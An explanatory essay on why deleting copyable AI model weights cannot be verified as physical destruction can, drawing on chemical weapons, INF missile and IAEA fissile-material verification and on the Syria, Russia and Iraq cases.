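# Why deletion of copyable digital information cannot be proven like physical destruction

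## What it means to prove that something no longer exists

In arms control, verification means one party to an agreement checking whether another is keeping it. When an agreement requires a state to get rid of something, the checking party has to satisfy itself that the thing is gone. Inspectors have done this for decades with missiles, chemical weapons and nuclear material. In the last few years, researchers have begun to ask whether anyone could do the same for a computer file, particularly one that contains a trained AI model.

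Suppose that State A has trained a powerful AI model and, under an agreement with State B, pledges to delete it. The model is a 2-terabyte file, which fits on a single consumer hard drive. State A later announces that it has deleted the file. State A is the *holder*, the party that has the thing and says it has destroyed or deleted it. State B is the *inspector*, the party that must decide whether to believe the claim. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), a study of how states might check one another's promises about AI, calls these roles the Prover and the Verifier.

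The file contains the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds to input. At two bytes per number, a 2-terabyte file holds about a trillion weights. Training is the long calculation that sets them, adjusting them repeatedly as the model works through its training data. Running the model afterwards requires neither the data nor further adjustment. A computer uses a fairly short program to combine the user's input with the weights and produce an answer. Anyone who has the file, that program and enough computers therefore has a working copy of the model.

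"Enough computers" can mean only a few. In *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips that do most AI computation), while a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. Barnett also estimates that the weights of the top open models, which their developers publish, take up around 1 terabyte, so the file in the example is large but not implausibly so.

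### Objects and patterns

The philosophical distinction between types and tokens helps clarify what State A would have to destroy. If a parent writes "homework" three times on a note, there is one *type*, the word "homework", and there are three *tokens*, the inscriptions. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, introduces the distinction with a similar example. The terms come from the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who pointed out in 1906 that a printed page has about twenty *the*s on it although English has only one word "the". For Peirce, a token is a single thing in a single place at any one time. The type itself is never on the page, and people use it only through its tokens.

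A missile is a token, meaning a particular object, and once a crew has cut it up, that missile no longer exists. It also belongs to a type, as a car belongs to a model, and a factory that still has the drawings can build another. But the drawings can't be used as a weapon. An adversary fears the missile itself, and replacing it takes metal, machinery and time.

With model weights, the adversary fears the pattern of numbers. Any storage medium can hold that pattern, including a drive, a backup tape, or the memory of a server running the model. Shredding one drive leaves the pattern intact wherever else it is stored, much as burning one copy of *War and Peace* does not destroy the novel. Any surviving copy has the same numbers, so State A can run the same model from it.

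Liebesman discusses at length whether types exist and, if so, what they are. State B can ignore that dispute. If a type is abstract, nobody can destroy it, and the only sensible meaning of "the weights no longer exist" is that no token of them remains. A token of the weights, or *copy*, is any stored data from which the holder can recover them. This includes compressed data, encrypted data if the key survives, and data split across ten drives in ten cities.

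### Three claims of increasing strength

Suppose State A declares to State B that forty drives in two data centres held the file, and lists the drives' serial numbers. State A might then be claiming any of three things, which people tend to conflate under the word "deleted".

A *local claim* is about one identified object or device, for example that drive 17 is now scrap or that it no longer holds the file. To accept the claim, State B needs to confirm that the drive it is shown is drive 17, then watch the drive being shredded or read it from end to end. Neither step is trivial (a device can misreport the contents of its own memory), but the task has a clear end.

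An *inventory claim* covers everything on a declared list. To verify one, State B must repeat the same kind of local check forty times and have some assurance that nobody swapped a drive between the rack and the shredder. If forty checks are too many, it can check a random sample and accept a little more doubt.

A *no-copy claim* is the claim that no copy of the file exists anywhere. This is the claim State B cares about, and even grinding all forty drives to powder wouldn't prove it, because a copy could exist on another drive.

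Inspectors call a declaration *correct* if what it lists is true, and *complete* if it leaves nothing out. Proving the inventory claim requires a list that matches, item by item, what State B finds. Proving the no-copy claim requires a complete list, and a correct list can still omit a copy.

This has happened with nuclear material. Under the non-proliferation treaties, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where, and international inspectors check those declarations on site. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that a system designed around declared facilities had repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. In each case, the weapons programme was discovered or the state gave it up before it had produced a weapon. Later arrangements added tips from national intelligence agencies and easier access to suspect sites. Baker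 knows of no major failure by the strongest version, though a violation that nobody uncovered would not be on record.

Nuclear inspectors also have a partial test of completeness called the *material balance*, in which they compare the amount of material in the records with the amount they measure. If a kilogram of plutonium is missing, the measured amount falls short of the recorded amount. Copying a file uses up none of the original, so there is no comparable check for digital copies.

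### One exhibit against a search

State A could prove in minutes that it still *had* the weights by running the model in front of State B's experts. Harack and colleagues describe the burden of proof as asymmetric, because a state can show that it has a capability by demonstrating it. They remark that the established way to prove possession of a nuclear weapon is to detonate one. A state without the capability has nothing to demonstrate, so it can only offer various kinds of evidence and hope that together they are convincing.

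Negative claims can be proven, so the saying that nobody can prove a negative does not explain why deletion of copyable information cannot be proven like physical destruction. Hales (2005), in *You Can Prove a Negative*, calls the saying flatly wrong and argues that one can prove a negative to the same extent as anything else. For example, checking 25, 26 and 27 proves that there is no prime number between 24 and 28. Likewise, a full and honest reading of drive 17 can prove that it does not hold the file.

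These negatives can be proven because there is a complete list of places to look and a way to search each one properly. The claim that no copy exists has no such list, because a copy could be on any storage device in the world, including ones that State A doesn't control if somebody stole the file before the deletion.

Harack and colleagues list three ways verification copes with the asymmetry in practice. Inspectors base their work on declared items, where the claims are concrete and limited in number. They look separately for omissions and inconsistencies in the declarations. They also use any necessary input that exists in a known and finite quantity, such as computing power. The more of it a state can account for in permitted uses, the less is left for forbidden ones. This last approach suits a ban on large training runs, which need thousands of chips. It helps much less with deletion,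 because 2 terabytes of storage is too little for its absence to show up in any national account.

Barnett worries that once other states know a model exists, it could be infeasible to verify to them that every copy is gone, even if every copy is gone. According to Harack and colleagues, one purpose of verification is to let parties that comply show that they comply. A State A that really did delete every copy may have no way to show it.

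### What a search that finds nothing is worth

State B can still search, and finding nothing can be evidence that nothing is there. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) argues that the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false in most of the cases to which people apply it. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US Secretary of Defense, used the motto in 2002 about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. If there are no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin, that is evidence that no bear has come by. Sherlock Holmes was likewise right to draw a conclusion from the dog that didn't bark.

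Stephens sets conditions for treating a lack of evidence as evidence that something doesn't exist. Someone must have looked, because a person who never went outside learns nothing about bears from not seeing tracks. The searcher must not already be certain that the thing exists. And the evidence must be more likely if the thing exists than if it doesn't, *given everything else the searcher knows*. This last condition fails if a friend staying at the cabin covers up every bear track. Smooth snow is then just as likely with a bear as without one, so the occupant learns nothing from it.

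Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, explains why in an essay on the site Read the Sequences. The probability someone assigns before looking is a weighted average of the two probabilities they might assign after looking. If finding a track would raise that probability, failing to find one must lower it.

By how much is another matter, and Stephens leaves it open. It depends on two numbers. Let *p* be the *prior probability*, the chance, as the inspector sees it before the check, that the holder kept something. Let *d* be the *detection probability*, the chance that the check would have found the hidden item if there was one. Assume also that the check never gives a false alarm. There are then two ways in which it can come up empty:

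- the holder kept something and the check missed it, which has probability p(1 − d);
- the holder kept nothing, which has probability 1 − p.

The *residual doubt*, the probability after the check that the holder kept something, is the share that the missed item takes of the total:

**residual doubt = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)**

Suppose a woman has lost an earring and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it fell off in her car. If it's there, a search with a good torch will find it nine times out of ten. She searches and finds nothing. Out of 100 such losses, 40 earrings would be in the car and the search would find 36 of them, leaving 4 in the car and 60 elsewhere. The chance that hers is in the car is therefore 4 in 64, or about 6 per cent. If she had taken only a quick glance, which would find it half the time, the chance would have fallen to 25 per cent. If she had looked in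 the neighbour's car instead, *d*, the chance of finding the earring if it's in her own car, would be zero, and the 40 per cent would not change however thoroughly she searched.

The same rule is easier to use with odds. A search that finds nothing multiplies the odds that something is there by (1 − d), so her odds fall from 40:60 to 4:60. A second search multiplies them by (1 − d) again, but only if its misses are independent of the first one's. If the earring has slipped under the seat rail, where the torch doesn't reach, searching again with the same torch will hardly help.

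Under the formula, if State B is certain of cheating before the check starts (*p* is 1), any check with *d* below 1 leaves it just as certain. Its residual doubt reaches zero only if *d* is 1 or it had no doubt to begin with. Harack and colleagues quote George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, who defended the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles in 1988 testimony: "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification."

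Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, questions whether detection probability is the right way to judge absent evidence. Brewer uses a case from paleogeology to show that scientists of the deep past often appeal to absent evidence, although they could seldom have expected to find any. Brewer thinks they are entitled to, because the appeal gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. That seems a reasonable defence of a research habit, since a geologist can treat a missing layer of rock as a prompt for further work and return to it in ten years. But State B has to decide by some date whether to keep its side of the agreement, and for that purpose a search that would probably have missed the file is worth very little. Brewer's point still applies in one respect, because a clean result ought to make an inspector ask why it was clean and whether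 someone has hidden the evidence.

The detection probability *d* depends on the claim being tested as well as on the check, including the quality of its instruments. Suppose State B reads all forty declared drives with equipment that never misses. For the inventory claim, *d* is close to 1, so a clean result removes nearly all doubt. For the no-copy claim, *d* is the chance that a copy State A had secretly kept would be on one of those forty drives. State A wrote the list and would be very unlikely to include a drive holding a secret copy, so *d* is close to zero and a clean result leaves State B's doubt almost unchanged.

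## How inspectors verify that weapons and fissile material are destroyed

Weapons inspectors also start from a list that the holder wrote, but they are better able than State B to find out whether it leaves anything out, because nerve agent, missiles and plutonium are heavy, scarce and hard to make. The procedures differ for chemical weapons, missiles and *fissile material*, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that makes a nuclear weapon explode.

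### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to declare and destroy their chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they do. The Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* contains the detailed rules.

Each state must give the coordinates of every storage site, a diagram of the bunkers and a list of their contents. The list gives the total weight of each chemical and, for each kind of munition, the calibre, the number of items and the nominal weight of chemical in each one. These figures should agree with one another. If a bunker contains 1,000 shells with a nominal fill of 6 kilograms each, it should hold about 6 tonnes of agent, and inspectors can check both numbers. States must also declare past transfers of more than a tonne of any chemical in a year, going back to 1946,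 and name the other country. If one state declares that it sold 40 tonnes of mustard gas and the buyer declares none, the OPCW knows that at least one declaration is wrong.

Once the state submits its declaration, it may move its weapons out of storage only to destroy them. Inspectors arrive promptly and count the stock, using seals that show whether anyone has removed anything during the count. They choose which items to examine and can open any container. They can also tag a shell for later sampling, using a tag that shows any attempt to remove or alter it. Instruments then monitor the site until it is empty, and inspectors return at 48 hours' notice on dates the state cannot predict.

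At least four hours before a shipment leaves for the destruction plant, the state must tell the inspectors there the types and quantities of items on board and whether any are tagged. Inspectors verify the shipment's arrival and count it again before destruction begins. A shell that left the bunker but never reached the plant would therefore show up as a difference between the two counts.

Inspectors are continuously present in the plant until destruction is complete. According to the OPCW, they follow operations on closed-circuit television and on the plant's process screens, and they review its records. The annex entitles them to check how much agent goes in, how the process runs, what comes out, and whether workers have mutilated the metal parts. If operators kept half the sarin and fed water into the reactor in its place, inspectors checking the output would find too little of sarin's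 breakdown products in the waste.

The annex defines destruction as a process that converts the chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" into a form unsuitable for making weapons. A state may choose its own method, such as incineration or neutralisation with another chemical, but it may not dump weapons at sea, bury them or burn them in open pits. The OPCW gives environmental reasons for these bans. The bans also help inspectors, because someone can dig up a buried shell.

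After each destruction period, OPCW staff confirm the quantity that the state reports having destroyed, and the confirmed quantities add up to a world total. OPCW (2023) announced that on 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last munition from any declared stockpile, at the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky. The total destroyed since 1997 was 72,304.34 tonnes. Eight states had declared that material, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the last item was an M55 rocket filled with sarin. The Convention's annex allows no extension of the destruction deadline beyond 15 years after entry into force, so the United States finished about eleven years late.

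The total, given to the nearest ten kilograms, nearly settles whether the declared stockpiles were destroyed. Inspectors were in the plant throughout, so they had a high chance of detecting a fake destruction. But the total covers only what states declared, and Syria's declarations turned out to be incomplete.

### Missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which George Shultz defended in 1988, came into force on 1 June of that year. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017), it banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads.

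The two governments built the checks into the treaty during the negotiations. *Intermediate range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021), a history of the talks, recounts that the United States proposed a comprehensive verification regime in March 1987. By July the Soviet Union had agreed in principle to exchange data, to have observers present when missiles were destroyed, and to allow inspections on its soil.

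The two sides first exchanged data on the numbers and locations of their missiles, launchers and support equipment. Inspectors visited the listed sites to check the figures and set a baseline for later verification. Each side then took its missiles to elimination sites named in advance and burned them, blew them up or cut them apart while the other side's inspectors watched and counted. Other teams confirmed that bases had closed, and for years afterwards each side could send inspectors to listed sites at short notice.

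The Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, or 2,692 in total, according to the Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* dates the completion to 1 June 1991, exactly three years after the treaty took effect. The treaty let each side remove the nuclear warhead and guidance system before destroying a missile, so inspectors verified the destruction of the missiles but not of the nuclear explosives they had carried.

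Inspectors sometimes had trouble telling the Soviet SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it did not, because the two looked identical from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that they carried different arrangements of warheads. Experts developed a detector that distinguished them by the neutrons coming off the warheads, without much disruption to the missile units. Fujimoto and Benz argue that the methods of nuclear verification all rely on physical measurements that trained experts on either side can check for themselves.

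Watching 1,846 missiles being destroyed would mean little if a factory were secretly building replacements. Each side therefore stationed inspectors permanently at a missile plant in the other's country, where they stayed for years. The Americans were at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* recounts that some of the Americans married young language graduates whom the Soviet Defence Ministry had hired to work at the Votkinsk post.

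The inspectors at Votkinsk watched the factory gate and did not need to see the production line, because an SS-20 is about 16 metres long and can leave a factory only through a large gate. This produced a *perimeter record*, a record outside the holder's control of what passed the boundary of a site during a stated period. Such a record covers only one site, so each government relied on its satellites and other intelligence to find any assembly plant elsewhere.

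The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a new missile in breach of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The dispute did not call into question the count of 2,692 destroyed missiles.

### Fissile material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and fuel plants into weapons. Destroying this material is harder than destroying a missile. Plutonium is an element, so burning it yields plutonium oxide, from which a chemist can recover the metal. According to the IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms (IAEA, 2022), inspectors can stop monitoring such material once the state has consumed it, diluted it until it is useless for nuclear purposes, or made it practicably irrecoverable.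 Until then, inspectors have to establish that none has gone missing.

To judge whether a gap matters, the agency uses the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for manufacturing losses. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent of the isotope uranium-235), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium, which needs further processing before it can be used in a weapon.

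The *material balance* that the previous section mentioned is an equation:

**MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE**

- *PB* is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, meaning the amount that the operator measured as present.
- *X* is the sum of everything that came in during the period, or that the plant produced.
- *Y* is the sum of everything that went out or that the plant used up.
- *PE* is the physical inventory at the end, from a new measurement.
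- *MUF*, "material unaccounted for", is what remains.

The part in brackets is the *book inventory*, the amount that should be there. If a store begins the year with 50 sealed fuel containers, receives 12 and ships 10, its book inventory is 52. If an inspector counts 51, the MUF is one container. MUF should be zero for separate, identifiable items, so the inspector has reason to investigate.

A *reprocessing plant* is harder to verify. It dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium, which is in solution in tanks and pipes for most of the process. Some sticks to the equipment and some leaves with the waste. Inspectors can only measure the plutonium, not count it, and every measurement has an error. The IAEA's glossary gives the expected uncertainty in closing such a plant's material balance as a standard deviation of 1 per cent.

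Suppose a large plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium. Over the year 7,500 kilograms come in and 7,440 go out, and the operator finds 235 kilograms at the end. The book inventory is 200 + 7,500 − 7,440 = 260 kilograms, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 25 kilograms, or about three significant quantities. But the standard deviation of MUF, taken as 1 per cent of the plutonium that came in, is 75 kilograms, or more than nine significant quantities. A plant with no diversion would often have a gap of 25 kilograms or more, so the inspector has no good reason to raise an alarm.

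Suppose the measurement error has a standard deviation of 75 kilograms, and the IAEA wants a plant with no plutonium missing to set off a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time. The alarm threshold then has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, at about 123 kilograms. If the plant's owner steals exactly that much, measurement error pushes the result below the threshold half the time. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the theft must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, or about 247 kilograms in total, enough for some 30 bombs.

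Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated a similar figure in 1990 for the reprocessing plant that Japan was planning at Rokkasho. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives Miller's result as 246 kilograms, from a calculation that assumes the operator took a physical inventory once a year.

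The test is almost useless for detecting the theft of a single significant quantity. Taking 8 kilograms shifts the expected MUF by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which raises the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to about 6. The formula for residual doubt in the previous section assumed no false alarms. If the detection probability is *d* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the absence of an alarm multiplies the odds of cheating by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), which here is 0.938/0.95, or about 0.99. An inspector who thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the owner had taken 8 kilograms would still put it at about 40 per cent after a test with no alarm.

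Closing the balance more often helps. A monthly balance covers about 625 kilograms, and if the 1 per cent still holds, inspectors could detect a loss of about 21 kilograms with 95 per cent probability. That is still more than two significant quantities, and an owner who knew the threshold could take a few kilograms each month. Inspectors can add up the monthly results, because random errors partly cancel over a year, but an error that always goes the same way, such as one from a badly calibrated tank, doesn't cancel. The IAEA therefore also uses seals and cameras, so that anyone who removes plutonium has to evade them as well as the accounting.

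Lyman, who worked at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry, describes several gaps that have occurred in practice. In 2003 Japan admitted that its Tokai reprocessing plant had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than should have arrived in spent fuel since 1977. The shortfall was about 25 significant quantities and nearly 3 per cent of all the plutonium the plant had handled. A few months later Japan cut the figure to 59 kilograms, attributing 106 kilograms of the rest to liquid waste, 12 to the metal cladding of the fuel rods and 29 to radioactive decay. Lyman questions how anyone could know these figures so precisely, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste.

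At a nearby plant that made plutonium fuel, the material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kilograms by 1994. The operator thought most of it was powder stuck inside the *gloveboxes*, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. The IAEA wanted to cut them open and measure the powder directly. After the dispute became public, the operator gave way, spent $100 million cleaning out the old gloveboxes and installing new ones, and in 1996 reported an MUF below 10 kilograms. Lyman takes the two-year delay as evidence that the system is too slow, which is fair. But the operator could eventually account for most of the missing plutonium because it was in a physical place that people could search.

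### Why the checks work

Physical verification depends on the conservation of matter. Material missing from the books has either moved elsewhere or turned into something else in a predictable amount. In 2005 the operators of the Thorp reprocessing plant in England discovered that a broken pipe had been leaking for months. By then 83 cubic metres of solution, containing an estimated 190 kilograms of plutonium, had escaped. Several safety indicators had malfunctioned, and Lyman notes that the first sign came from the staff who kept the plutonium accounts, which showed that too little material was arriving downstream. The staff took eight months to detect the loss, a poor result for a system meant to detect a theft within one month.

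Conservation also lets chemical inspectors predict quantities. In *binary* chemical weapons, two less harmful ingredients mix in flight to form the nerve agent. Under the annex, the weight of one ingredient is used to calculate how much agent it could produce and how much of the other ingredient the state must destroy. Without conservation there would be no book inventory, because even a perfect record of everything that entered and left a plant would not show what should still be there.

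*Production is slow and costly, and it leaves traces.* People keep records of expensive things, and the record keepers often have different interests from the holder. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes the first reprocessing plant the IAEA inspected, in 1969 at West Valley, New York. Power companies that sent fuel there usually had their own agent watch the measurements, because the amount recovered affected the financial settlement. Some of these agents sent samples to independent laboratories. The IAEA later took up the practice.

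Inspectors can also reconstruct past production from physical evidence in the plants, a method that the physicist Steve Fetter described under the name *nuclear archaeology* in 1993. Many states made their plutonium in reactors with a core of graphite blocks. The neutrons that turn uranium into plutonium also change the proportions of isotopes in the graphite's trace impurities. An inspector can measure those proportions in a small sample from a block and estimate how many neutrons passed through it over the reactor's lifetime. With samples from across the core, the inspector can estimate roughly how much plutonium the reactor made, without relying on the operator's records of its output.

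Uranium enrichment leaves a different trace, a large mass of depleted uranium. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, so 10 tonnes of it contain about 70 kilograms. Enrichment concentrates some of this in the product. If inspectors find nearly 10 tonnes of depleted uranium with 0.3 per cent uranium-235, it contains about 30 kilograms, so the other 40 must be in the product or the waste. If the state declares a product containing only 25 kilograms, it must account for the remaining 15.

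South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh, and around 1990 it decided to give them up. Workers dismantled the weapons with no foreign inspector present. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, but President F. W. de Klerk did not reveal the weapons until March 1993. By then officials had destroyed much of the technical documentation, which left inspectors with few weapon drawings to examine.

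Inspectors in South Africa had access to the enrichment plant, its operating records and the uranium. Their first attempt to account for the uranium-235 left an apparent discrepancy, and they went back through the operating records to resolve it. The IAEA concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium South Africa had declared was consistent with what the plant could have produced, given the uncertainties in such data. Inspectors also supervised the sealing of the shafts South Africa had drilled in the Kalahari desert for a nuclear test.

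A finding of "consistent with" is weaker than a count, and the method gives less assurance for larger programmes. For graphite reactors, an estimate of plutonium production within a few per cent is a good result. For a state that made 50 tonnes of plutonium, a 3 per cent error is 1.5 tonnes, or nearly 190 significant quantities. South Africa was an easy case because its programme was small and its government wanted inspectors to believe it. Still, if production left no traces, an inspector who arrived after the weapons and drawings were gone would have only the government's word.

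*Inspectors can count items and tag them.* Under START, the later treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, some missiles carried a unique identifier. Inspectors read it before destruction began, so the holder could not present a substitute or have the same missile counted twice. Counting also makes sampling possible. Suppose a state has replaced 10 of the 1,000 shells in a bunker with dummies. Inspectors who open 100 shells at random have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy. If the state has replaced 50, the chance rises above 99 per cent. This is why the annex lets the inspectors choose the items. Inspectors need to tell items apart to know that what they saw destroyed was what the state had declared, and they need to count the items to calculate how likely a sample is to reveal cheating.

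Hiding a larger stockpile takes more room and more people. A hundred tonnes of nerve agent need bunkers, guards, lorries and staff who know how to stop the shells leaking, and any of these may attract attention. Baker's review of nuclear treaties lists several ways states look for such signs outside declared sites, including satellites, human sources and monitoring of what a suspect state buys. Faking evidence also takes labour. At a German reprocessing plant that ran from 1971 to 1990, inspectors copied down readings from paper chart recorders on 25 tanks. Ehinger and Johnson point out that these were the operator's own instruments, so the data were not secure in themselves, but the operator would have had to falsify many charts by hand and make them agree to deceive inspectors.

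Small amounts of fissile material are easy to hide. Eight kilograms of plutonium metal would fit into a mug. Inspectors gain most of their confidence from the difficulty of hiding the plant that made the material, or a stockpile large enough to matter in a war. If a large arsenal were as easy to hide as a small one, the worst violations would be no easier to detect than the most trivial.

Missiles cannot be copied the way digital files can, so destroying most of an arsenal removes most of the threat, even when some doubt remains about the rest. If the Soviet Union had held back 50 of its 1,846 missiles, it could not also have presented those 50 at an elimination site, so it would have had to leave them off the list or find substitutes. To regain its old strength, it would have had to build 1,796 more, with American inspectors at the factory gate. If it could have copied missiles as easily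 as files, destroying the other 1,796 would have gained the United States almost nothing, and its inspectors would have had to find all 50.

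## Doubt that remains after physical disarmament

Inspectors who watch a crew cut up a missile learn nothing about missiles the state did not declare. A sceptic could therefore argue that physical disarmament does not prove absence either, and that State B, which cannot rule out a hidden copy of the weights, is in the same position as every previous weapons inspector. The cases of Syria, Russia and Iraq all give this argument some support.

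### Syria

In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. Facing the threat of air strikes, Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September. It submitted its initial declaration on 23 October, according to an OPCW chronology (2023).

Syria disclosed 41 chemical facilities at 23 sites, according to al-bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader for chemical weapons talks*, and the OPCW now counts 26 declared locations. An international operation removed and disposed of the declared chemicals, which totaled 1,308 tonnes according to Kimball's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* (2026). Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. Accounting for the declared inventory went well for a country in the middle of a civil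 war.

The remaining doubt was about Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons. By March 2021 Syria had amended it 17 times, over 24 rounds of talks with an OPCW team that kept finding gaps in it. According to the OPCW, the amendments added a production facility, four research sites, five chemical warfare agents and several thousand large munitions. It is hard to see how a government could forget five chemical agents, even if it might lose track of some shells during a war.

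In 2016 the head of the OPCW complained that many of Syria's answers were "not scientifically or technically plausible". Investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out two sarin attacks on the town of Ltamenah in 2017, three years after the declared chemicals had left the country. Al-bab points out that the government must have either kept some sarin or made more.

Inspectors could not find the missing weapons, but they could tell that Syria's account was inconsistent. They listed 26 unresolved issues and had closed seven by May 2026. They could not determine how much was missing. In December 2021, the OPCW's head referred to the possible production of "unknown quantities of chemical weapons", according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

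Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government began to open sites and archives. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) describes the situation in late May 2026. More than 100 locations beyond the 26 declared may have been involved in the programme. Inspectors had visited more than 20 locations. Samples from decaying buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army was investigating. A team that arrived in early May had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several undeclared locations.

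The rockets found in Syria included the type that struck Ghouta, according to Flatoff (2026) in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. In June Syria amended its declaration again, adding a production facility, a chemical for making nerve agents, some empty munitions and two storage sites, a UN official told the Security Council (UN, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. The bombs belonged to a category that covers unfilled munitions, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). In early November a team identified what the OPCW believes to be equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, Ibrahim (2026) reports for the Syrian state news agency in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted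 regime*.

Russia, which had backed Assad, told the Security Council that it doubted the finds were his. It argued that armed groups had held much of the country during the war and that Islamic State had used chemical agents. The OPCW has also found that Islamic State used them, according to the Associated Press (2026), so a stray cylinder is weak evidence against Assad. Aerial bombs are harder to attribute to armed groups because they are useful mainly to an air force. In any case, Assad's government had already admitted to leaving thousands of munitions off its first declaration.

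Inspectors went to high-priority locations first, so nobody can work out what remains by multiplying the finds so far by the number of sites still to visit. Syria's new government has good reason to want a complete list, but Mohamad Katoub, its ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not "believe that we'll be able to have a 100-percent accurate declaration". The government has handed over more than 100,000 documents, but its foreign minister says that Assad's officials hid or destroyed others, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

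### Russia

On 27 September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons. The stockpile was 39,967 tonnes, more than half of all the chemical weapons that states have ever declared. Inspectors had monitored the work for years, and there is no serious dispute that the declared stockpile is gone.

Just over five months later, on 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. They survived. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after spraying her wrist from a perfume bottle her partner had found. The bottle contained the same poison, one of the Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had developed and Russia had never declared.

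Theresa May, then the British prime minister, told Parliament eight days after the attack that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible. She said that either the Russian state had done it or it had lost control of its nerve agent. Britain later charged two men whom it identified as Russian military intelligence officers. It also said that Russia had made and stockpiled small quantities of Novichok within the previous decade. Britain repeated its accusation against "Russian operatives" in November 2026, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

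Russia denies all the allegations. Its officials said that it had destroyed its entire stock under international supervision and that other countries, including Britain, could have made the agent. The two suspects told Russian television that they had gone to Salisbury as tourists to see the cathedral.

OPCW laboratories confirmed the British identification of the poison and noted its high purity, but their job was not to say who made it. High purity suggests a well-equipped laboratory but does not show whose it was. The British case is strong and rests mainly on police work and intelligence. If it is right, Russia either hid some Novichok while inspectors were counting its declared weapons or made a fresh batch. Inspectors at the destruction plants could not have detected either, because they were measuring tonnes and the attackers needed only enough to fill a perfume bottle.

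### Iraq

Syria kept weapons that it claimed not to have. Iraq got rid of weapons but could not convince others that they were gone. State A would face the same problem as Iraq after an honest deletion.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, and any missiles with a range over 150 kilometres, under UN inspection. Iraq declared part of what it had. The inspectors then supervised the destruction of about 690 tonnes of chemical agent and more than 38,000 munitions.

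In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed much of the weaponry it had not declared. It invited no witnesses because it wanted to hide the scale of its programmes. The following year it admitted destroying missiles and chemical weapons, but until 1995 it denied ever having made biological weapons. From then on, it was asking inspectors to believe in destruction that no outsider had seen, on the word of officials who had lied to them for four years.

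How well Iraq could support its story depended on what it had destroyed. The inspectors knew from the Soviet Union that it had sold Iraq 819 Scud missiles. They dug up the wreckage of the missiles that Iraq had secretly blown up, counted the parts, and eventually accounted for 817.

Anthrax was much harder to verify. Iraq said it had grown 8,500 litres and later destroyed it all. Because Iraq had not bought the anthrax, there were no supplier's records to check that total against. The inspectors did have some information about Iraq's imports of growth medium, the nutrient the bacteria feed on, and could estimate how much anthrax it would support. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, told the Security Council that Iraq's latest declaration had left out 650 kilograms of imported medium, enough for about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax.

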